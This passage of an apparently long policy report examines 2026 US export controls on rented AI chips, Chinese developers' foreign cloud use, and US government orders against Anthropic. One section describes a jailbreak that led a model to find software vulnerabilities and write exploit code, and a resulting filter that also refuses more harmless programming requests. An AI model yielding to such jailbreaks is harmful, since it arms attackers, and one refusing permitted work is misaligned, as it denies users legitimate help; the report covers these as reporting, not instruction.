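The definition stops a provider from dividing one large cluster into several nominally separate data centres. But it could describe much of an ordinary hyperscaler's network, since customers routinely copy data between zones and regions. If all of a hyperscaler's regions counted as linked, 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in São Paulo, all rented to Chinese customers, would together exceed the threshold. Whether the regions count as linked may depend on how strictly BIS interprets "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold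 and the method of counting chips across sites in their comments.

The definition does not obviously cover a developer that rents 700 H100s from each of five independent providers. The developer would have 3,500 GPUs in total, but no provider or group of linked data centres would exceed the limit. Training one model across all five would be slow and awkward, but the developer could easily divide inference among them.

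### Changes of use and existing services

The rule also applies if a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived, because chips stay in service for years and a data centre's customers change. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

The Export Administration Regulations define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in the end use or end user of an item there. Renting chips to a new customer can therefore trigger a licence requirement even if the chips stay in their racks. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use this definition to regulate rented machines without changing its view that computing services are not exports.

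A separate provision requires data centres that already served such customers before November 19 to obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so slow processing at BIS could force an operator to choose between dropping the customer and missing the deadline.

A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS would mainly punish the operator by limiting its supply of new chips. That is a serious threat to a growing cloud company. An operator with no plans to expand might keep its Chinese customer, although it would risk being unable to replace broken or outdated machines.

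Chinese developers' access to rented chips will depend largely on how BIS handles these applications. Case-by-case review allows officials to approve most applications or almost none.

### Recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos each person sees. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exemption also lets data centres keep a good deal of harmless business with Chinese internet companies.

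Recommender systems run on the same accelerators as other AI, so it can be hard for a cloud provider to tell what a customer is using them for. A social media company might use a cluster to recommend videos during the day and to train a language model at night. The provider normally cannot read the customer's code, so it may have to rely on the customer's own description. It could look for the steady activity that usually accompanies training, but large recommender systems need training too.

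The provider could ask for a contractual promise and investigate anything suspicious. These steps might be enough to show that the provider did not know about a forbidden use, but they would not prevent one.

### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The rule covers these countries because BIS considers them to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

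The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, provided someone reports the shipments. Gayed says the first monthly reporting cycle starts on December 1, 2026. Stan says the exempt companies file the reports, but Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. Morrison Foerster's account fits better with how export controls usually work, since the exporter is normally responsible for the paperwork.

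In these five countries, the exemption gives American clouds an advantage over Singaporean, Japanese and French competitors as well as Chinese ones such as Alibaba, because all of them have to apply for licences. Even if BIS eventually approved every application, the delay could hurt these competitors when chips are scarce and customers want capacity at once. Banks might also hesitate to lend for a data centre that did not yet have a licence.

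Gayed welcomes this rule for favouring American companies in five fast-growing markets. He was recommending Nvidia's shares at the time, but the advantage he describes follows from the rule's text. BIS can defend the exemption on security grounds, since it can more easily investigate and punish an American parent company if chips go missing. The exemption may serve both purposes, and its effect on customers is the same whatever the reason for it.

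The exemption makes things worse for a developer in Singapore that wants to avoid American operators, because it will help American clouds grow and hinder the non-American ones the developer might turn to. If the licences are slow or hard to get, this part of the rule will concentrate more computing in American hands and increase the number of data centres whose operators must obey American orders.

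§ 744.24 still applies to American cloud providers, because the exemption covers only the licence for the destination. An American hyperscaler in Singapore that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies needs a licence, just as a local competitor would.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the affected countries to have advanced processors made abroad. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips, and these designers now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Malaysian company that designed its own accelerator to avoid the licence requirement could still face US export controls when it tried to have the chip made.

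According to BIS, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse position in the export control system. BIS could also put the companies involved on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. A country that hosts data centres therefore has a reason to help enforce American rules on its own territory.

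The new rule, though, restricts far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule would have. Its licence requirement applies to only five countries, whereas the earlier rule would have put more than 120 in its limited group. The new rule also formally repeals the earlier controls on model weights and the country limits, which would have restricted even American hyperscalers' data centres abroad.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

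In the rule, BIS also makes several assertions about the legal status of data centres that already gave Chinese companies remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant but contestable.

The disagreement is probably about what "for" means. Before November, exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters in China. Suppose an exporter sold chips to a Malaysian data centre, knowing that the data centre would rent all of them to one Chinese company. BIS could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company, so the exporter should have had a licence. The exporter could reply that the chips were for the Malaysian operator and that the Chinese company had only bought a computing service, which BIS had placed outside the EAR in 2009.

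The exporter seems to have the better case where a Chinese company was one of a data centre's many customers. BIS's actions also support that case. In May 2026 it told genuine data centre operators that they need not stop ongoing use, and in November it gave existing services 90 days to get a licence. BIS would have been unlikely to do either if the activity had plainly been illegal all along. The exporter's case is weaker if the data centre was built for a single Chinese tenant, especially if the tenant chose the chips or paid for them in advance.

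The answer matters to companies that had Chinese customers in 2025 but have none now. If BIS is right, they could face penalties for shipments they had believed were lawful. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", but it is a large change for data centre operators that relied on the advisory opinions.

### Congress and the power over remote access

The 2009 opinion reflected a limit in the law as well as BIS's own policy. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items but does not mention remote access, so the November rule had to start from chips.

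The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access to items much as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

The bill would mainly fill the gaps in § 744.24. BIS could then restrict a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia even though nobody had exported them. The bill would also make it harder for a data centre operator to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers by treating a change of tenant as a transfer.

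Such a law could affect developers outside China too. If remote access counted as an export, BIS could apply its existing methods to cloud accounts, including notifying an individual company that it needs a licence. At present, putting the French developer on the Entity List would stop suppliers from sending it controlled chips without permission. It would probably not stop the hyperscaler from renting machines to the developer, because under the 2009 opinion the hyperscaler exports nothing to its customer.

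### What the rules mean for the French developer

The November rule gives the American government no basis for cutting off the French developer, because the company is headquartered in France and has no Chinese parent. Renting 100,000 H100s in Frankfurt would not bring the data centre any closer to the threshold.

That would change if a Chinese company bought the developer. The developer's 2,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the limit, so the hyperscaler would need a licence to keep providing all of them. Without one, it could provide at most 757, or 38% of the cluster, even if it had no other Chinese customers. Those might be enough to keep the live service running, but training would take more than twice as long.

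The legal part of the third premise therefore holds for large Chinese customers, although the government cuts them off through a licence requirement rather than a direct order. Export controls do not yet give the government a legal basis for cutting off the French developer. It would have to write a new rule, complete the rule on special measures, or use sanctions, which have a separate legal basis.

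BIS could impose a new rule quickly. Companies had to comply with the November rule three days after seeing it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The act also exempts BIS from the usual court review of agencies' decisions. The French developer could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have fewer grounds for a challenge than it would against most other American regulators.

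## How Chinese AI developers' access to rented chips was restricted

The fourth premise is that the American government uses, or might credibly use, its power over rented computing. The best test of this is the case of Chinese AI developers, the main target of the remote-access rule of November 2026. They had been renting American-designed accelerators outside China for years, mostly legally, and some had deals in progress when the rule took effect.

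### What Chinese developers rented abroad

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and others were training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres (cited in 황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*).

The best-documented rental is in Norway. Nscale, a neocloud based in London, had to disclose its main sources of income when it filed for a stock market listing in the United States. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about $24 million of its $33 million revenue in 2025 came from Spring, ByteDance's unit in Singapore. Spring was paying for 2,304 Nvidia B200s at Glomfjord. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 83 million, which is nearly seven times the limit in the November rule and equivalent to about 5,200 H100s.

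Nscale's prospectus mentioned Spring only in an appendix and did not name ByteDance. The Financial Times named ByteDance as the user in September 2026, according to *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (Seglsten, 2026).

Other rentals are known mainly from press reports. Bloomberg has linked ByteDance and Alibaba to several operators in Malaysia and Singapore (cited in Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). The New York Times has written about Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (cited in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*).

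| Developer | Operator and place | Known scale | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | Nscale's filing, though the press named ByteDance |
| Probably ByteDance | DayOne, a Singapore company expanding in Malaysia | 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026 | Reuters, which inferred the customer's name |
| ByteDance | Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | Not public | Press reports |
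| ByteDance | Aolani, Singapore | Not public | Press reports |
| Alibaba | Digital Halo, Malaysia | Not public | Press reports |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Singapore | Megaspeed's main customer | Press reports |

The New York Times also looked at 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. That count is a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers were using, because one of these data centres might serve ByteDance alone while another serves mostly American customers. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the chips.

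Smaller laboratories were looking abroad too. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, reportedly approached European neoclouds about access to Nvidia chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

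### Which rentals were lawful

In August 2026, a Chinese company could still legally rent Nvidia chips by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The enforcement arm of BIS was then making two lists, one of countries where black markets illegally moved restricted chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies legally used the chips remotely.

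On this basis, ByteDance's rental in Norway was probably lawful, although a supplier would have needed a licence to ship the same chips to a data centre that ByteDance owned. BIS now disputes the legality of some earlier arrangements, but it has not publicly accused Nscale or ByteDance of breaking the rules.

After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a senior White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc writes that the official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. If Moonshot was only renting the chips from an independent Thai operator, its remote use of them was legal.

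Bloomberg later reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where the sale of those chips is banned. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Even if they are genuine, any breach would concern how the chips entered China, not the use of foreign cloud services.

### Megaspeed

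Accounts of Megaspeed show the same confusion. American officials suspect it of helping chips reach China illegally, while some reports, such as *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), say it is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. If Megaspeed only sold remote access, Alibaba could have been its biggest customer without either company breaking American law.

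Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million, according to company filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It recorded less than $1 million in cash spent on investments in 2024, so the money for its equipment probably came from elsewhere, such as credit or customers' advance payments. The New York Times reports that Alibaba was both its main financial backer and its main customer, which would help explain how its assets grew so much with so little cash spending.

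Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases come from the press. The New York Times puts them at more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips over several years, while Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites more than $4.8 billion in two years. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 per GPU for its site near Paris, and at that rate $4.8 billion would pay for about 80,000 GPUs.

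The Commerce and Justice Departments gave the American account in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the day BIS made its new rule public. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local law enforcement (CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, though its statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

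Singapore has been investigating under its own laws since February 2025. Police suspect that Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations when they bought servers, which then went through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly further. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but they warned the executive for giving them inaccurate information. The investigation of the company continues, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

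Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to count all its GPUs (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)).

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in late November the American government put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting chips. Like Nvidia's refusal to sell, the listing does not turn off machines already running.

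### Contracts, licences and loans after the rule

Chinese developers had little time to prepare for the rule. On November 12, four days before it became public, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected tighter restrictions. The report relied on three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). One of China's main cloud providers had internally discussed reserving capacity abroad, but it is unclear whether any company signed a contract in time.

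Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days of the announcement, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer losing rented capacity because of the rule. The prospect of needing a licence was apparently enough to end the deal, as BIS does not seem to have refused a licence or ordered anyone to cancel. The deal faced two licence requirements, since the rule covers both large Chinese customers and any advanced chips going to Indonesia.

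Bloomberg reported on November 19 that Nscale needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. Nscale is British, the data centres are in Europe, and the customer that signed for the Norwegian chips is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The United States has authority over the rental mainly because Nvidia's chips are subject to its export controls. An earlier draft, described by 황, would also have put Norway on the list of countries that need a licence for new chips. The final version left Norway out, but the restriction on Chinese customers applies worldwide and so still affects ByteDance's rental.

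Nscale could probably do without ByteDance's business. Its largest customer, presumably still ByteDance, provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025. The company expects that share to fall below 20% for 2026 as a whole as contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow. When chips are scarce, a provider can replace a Chinese customer with an American one fairly easily, so it has less reason to push for a licence. Nscale declined to comment, and no decision on a licence appears to be public.

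The rule may affect lending more widely than it affects existing contracts. Bloomberg identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion in total, that faced delays, extra checks or missing lenders, according to Faisal's article on the loans. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes Bridge responsible for complying with American export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. One bank decided against a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, and several were reconsidering a $480 million loan for Aolani.

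No one had reported a cancelled loan by late November, but bankers in Singapore expected delays of six to twelve months in loans for GPUs in the region. Delays can do lasting damage in such a fast-growing business. Analysts at the credit rating agency S&P thought lenders would stay cautious even if the American government withdrew the rule at once.

Estimates of the total damage are much less certain. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure combines delayed business, which may return, with cancelled business. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen", but this is one anonymous person's guess.

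Share prices are even weaker evidence. Shares in Bitdeer and several other data centre operators have fallen by more than half since late September, according to the New York Times. The fall began about seven weeks before the rule, during a wider drop in AI shares, so the rule can explain only part of it.

### How Beijing and the host governments responded

China objected the day after the announcement. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of applying its law beyond its borders (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would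 be.

Malaysia cooperated with the United States, saying within two days of the announcement that data centres had to comply with the American rules (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Mustaffa reports that after the Entity List decision, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed and the six related companies. This went further than the American listing, which restricted the supply of goods to these companies, because a refusal of services could also take running machines offline.

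Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with either the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China invested about 38 billion. Losing some Chinese customers would perhaps hurt Malaysia less than losing its supply of American chips.

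Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but does act against companies that break its own laws, for example through fraud. This position limits the help the American government can expect from Singapore's police. It gives little protection to a Singapore cloud company that needs more Nvidia chips, because Nvidia can stop supplying it.

Nvidia has halted some sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the New York Times. In late November, Nvidia also said it would require foreign buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. These measures affect even operators with no Chinese customers.

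### China's own limits on foreign chips and clouds

The Chinese government also restricts its developers' use of foreign technology, partly to create demand for domestic chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only domestic AI chips.

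These restrictions applied to chips installed in China and did not forbid companies from renting chips abroad. If anything, they made foreign rentals more attractive to developers that wanted to keep using Nvidia's software. The American rule now restricts those rentals, so a developer can face pressure from the Chinese government to avoid Nvidia chips at home and from the US government to stop renting them abroad.

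Foreign clouds are also of limited use for serving customers in China. Chinese law restricts the transfer of personal and other sensitive data out of the country, and some transfers need a security review. A developer can fairly easily train a model in Malaysia on public text, but it would have more trouble sending Chinese users' conversations there for inference. Foreign hyperscalers also can't simply open their own cloud regions in mainland China, so Chinese companies operate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services there.

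ByteDance's foreign capacity is therefore not a full substitute for capacity in China. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the American rule by training more in China and using foreign data centres for inference. Those data centres could serve the laboratories' foreign users, as long as each one stays below the threshold or gets a licence.

### Whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI

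Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, told investors in November that the new restrictions would limit the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model, while Alibaba is using more of its own chips (Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026)). Lau's warning deserves some weight because Tencent had reasons not to alarm its investors, though executives can also have reasons to blame a foreign government for delays.

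Chinese developers have nevertheless released very good models. According to Stanciuc, Kimi K3's benchmark results at its release in July 2026 were only slightly behind those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. A Chinese laboratory had therefore come close to the frontier despite years of chip controls. But Kimi K3 came out four months before the rule, when Moonshot could still legally rent Nvidia chips in most of the world, so its results don't show how a laboratory would fare after also losing access to foreign clouds.

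Lau's forecast came after the rule, but several other things changed in the same few weeks. Nvidia halted sales in the region, and the chip manufacturers TSMC and Samsung suspended some supplies to China, according to Radar Digital. The suspensions could hurt Chinese companies that design their own accelerators but have them made abroad, even if they never rented a foreign machine. Chips were also already scarce worldwide.

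Smuggling makes it even harder to separate the effects. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. Epoch AI's earlier figure for 2024 alone was about 100,000. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is roughly right, smuggled chips may have mattered more to Chinese developers as a group than the known foreign rentals.

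A better test would compare developers that relied heavily on foreign clouds, such as ByteDance, with similar developers that trained mostly in China, but few companies publish where they train their models or which chips they use. The effect on new models would also take months to appear, and operators have until February 17, 2027 to get licences for their existing Chinese customers.

The fourth premise holds for Chinese developers even if that test shows their models are as good as before. The United States has used its power over chips to restrict rented computing, and at least one developer lost a large contract within days.

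The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 because it sees China as a rival. It has no similar policy towards France, so it is harder to say what the restrictions mean for the French developer. But American policy towards Chinese customers was erratic. In 2026 the government allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and the Commerce Department shelved its own draft restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Then a rule written by other parts of the government took effect three days after it was announced. If the United States ever acted against a French company, the company might get just as little warning.

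## US government orders against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government also acted against Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. The argument about dependence is weaker for an American company, but the case is evidence that the government readily uses its powers outside its rivalry with China. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. A few months earlier, the defence secretary had told military contractors, including the cloud providers that supply nearly all of Anthropic's computing power, to stop doing business with the company.

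### The export directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Customers could use Fable 5 from the first day through Anthropic's own services and on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

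At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

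Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The Associated Press had reported the shutdown by 10:29 that evening, about five hours after the letter arrived (ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)).

American export controls have long covered sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States, which counts as an export to the person's country. It is less clear why using a model over the internet should count, since BIS had earlier held that running software remotely was not an export. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a guide for businesses, identifies the directive as an "is informed" letter, an individual notice that BIS can issue without changing its rules. That would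 explain how the department acted so fast. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and no court appears to have examined the directive's legal basis.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

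### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. They used prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Officials had reason to take this seriously. Chow reports that Anthropic itself had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards. The company also describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Since the two share an underlying model, anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5. Waiting for a full investigation would have left the model open to attackers.

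The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

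Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. At first the government had offered only verbal evidence, and its letter did not explain the security concern. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tested at least eight other models and found that all could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, so a foreigner barred from Fable 5 could have got the same help from it.

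The company also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that let developers volunteer their models for government vetting before release, so developers had no published rule on what would trigger a ban.

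Dozens of security executives sided with Anthropic in an open letter, calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use such models to find flaws in their own software, so taking the models offline hurts defenders too.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak was not very dangerous. The company had an interest in the result, but outsiders could repeat the tests on publicly available models. The tests are weaker evidence that officials' first response was unreasonable, because officials had just learned of the jailbreak and could not know how much further it went. Before the model returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests from programmers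 more often.

Amazon's role was awkward because it is Anthropic's investor, cloud supplier and competitor. According to press reports cited by Roytburg, Amazon took its findings to the White House, and some say it told Anthropic first. One analyst suspected a commercial motive, but Amazon's researchers may have been alarmed by what they found. They seem to have tested the released model like any other user, without looking into Anthropic's cloud account.

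### What happened on the three big clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines and also sell access to other companies' models. Amazon offered Fable 5 from its regions in northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to Yun (2026). All three clouds stopped offering the model when Anthropic withdrew it. On June 30 Anthropic said it would restore access on them "as quickly as possible", so their customers waited a little longer than users of Anthropic's own services.

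Getting the model from Stockholm did not protect European customers, because the directive depended on the user's nationality and Anthropic had to obey it everywhere. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that developers in India also lost both models overnight.

The directive applied to a model and its developer, not to rented chips. There are no reports of a similar order to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic kept its accelerators and continued to serve its older models. The directive would have affected the French developer only if its engineers used Fable 5.

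The directive was therefore not a cloud cut-off, but it shows that the government was willing to shut down a widely used American service within hours, harming users in allied countries. It also shows how an order can affect people it does not target when a company cannot tell permitted users from forbidden ones. A hyperscaler could easily find the French developer's account, but it would struggle to apply an order covering every foreign national, because it knows which company pays for an account but usually not who uses it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality.

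Amazon, Microsoft and Google responded by joining Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse and a share of its computing power for government testing.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI did so without a public order. It may have had its own reasons, but it had also just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the administration. The fourth premise covers this kind of influence as well as formal orders.

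### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The earlier dispute came much closer to threatening a developer's access to cloud computing. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

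On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what he threatened to do if it refused. He would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

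Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, set out its case in a four-page memo. He argued that a supplier that reserved a say over military uses might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, and that its leaders had expected commanders to call the company to ask for an exception. These are reasonable worries for a customer whose soldiers' lives may depend on the software.

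Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that existing law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also told the court that it could not see, alter or shut down the copies of Claude running on military systems, and the government did not dispute this.

Michael applies the argument about dependence to the Pentagon as the worried customer. The Pentagon was less exposed than a company that rents its machines, because its copies of Claude would have kept working even if Anthropic had wanted to stop them. The administration still wanted more protection. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying models that the military relies on.

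### The threat to Anthropic's suppliers

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the post required them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost the computers it needed to train new models and run Claude. This is the closest the American government is known to have come to cutting off a major American AI developer from its cloud providers.

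The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it, and the government's lawyer refused to agree to a court order blocking it. Rita Lin, the judge in California, observed that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it. A ban without a legal basis can therefore still pressure a cloud company that wants government work.

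The formal orders of early March were much narrower. Hegseth issued them under two laws that each let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
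| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |

Under § 3252, the designation barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. By March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into defence contracts.

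These orders restricted Anthropic's sales to the military but did not stop military contractors from selling to Anthropic. Amazon could still rent accelerators to Anthropic, for example, though it could not build Claude into a system for the Pentagon. Wiley Rein noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that the formal action differed from the February posts, since the government had not issued an exclusion order covering all federal agencies under the 2018 law.

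None of the three big cloud providers appears to have stopped supplying Anthropic. Amazon agreed in April to invest billions more in the company, all three providers offered Fable 5 in June, and AWS (2026) was advertising its successor, Fable 5.1, in September. Four technology trade associations, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket published with Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

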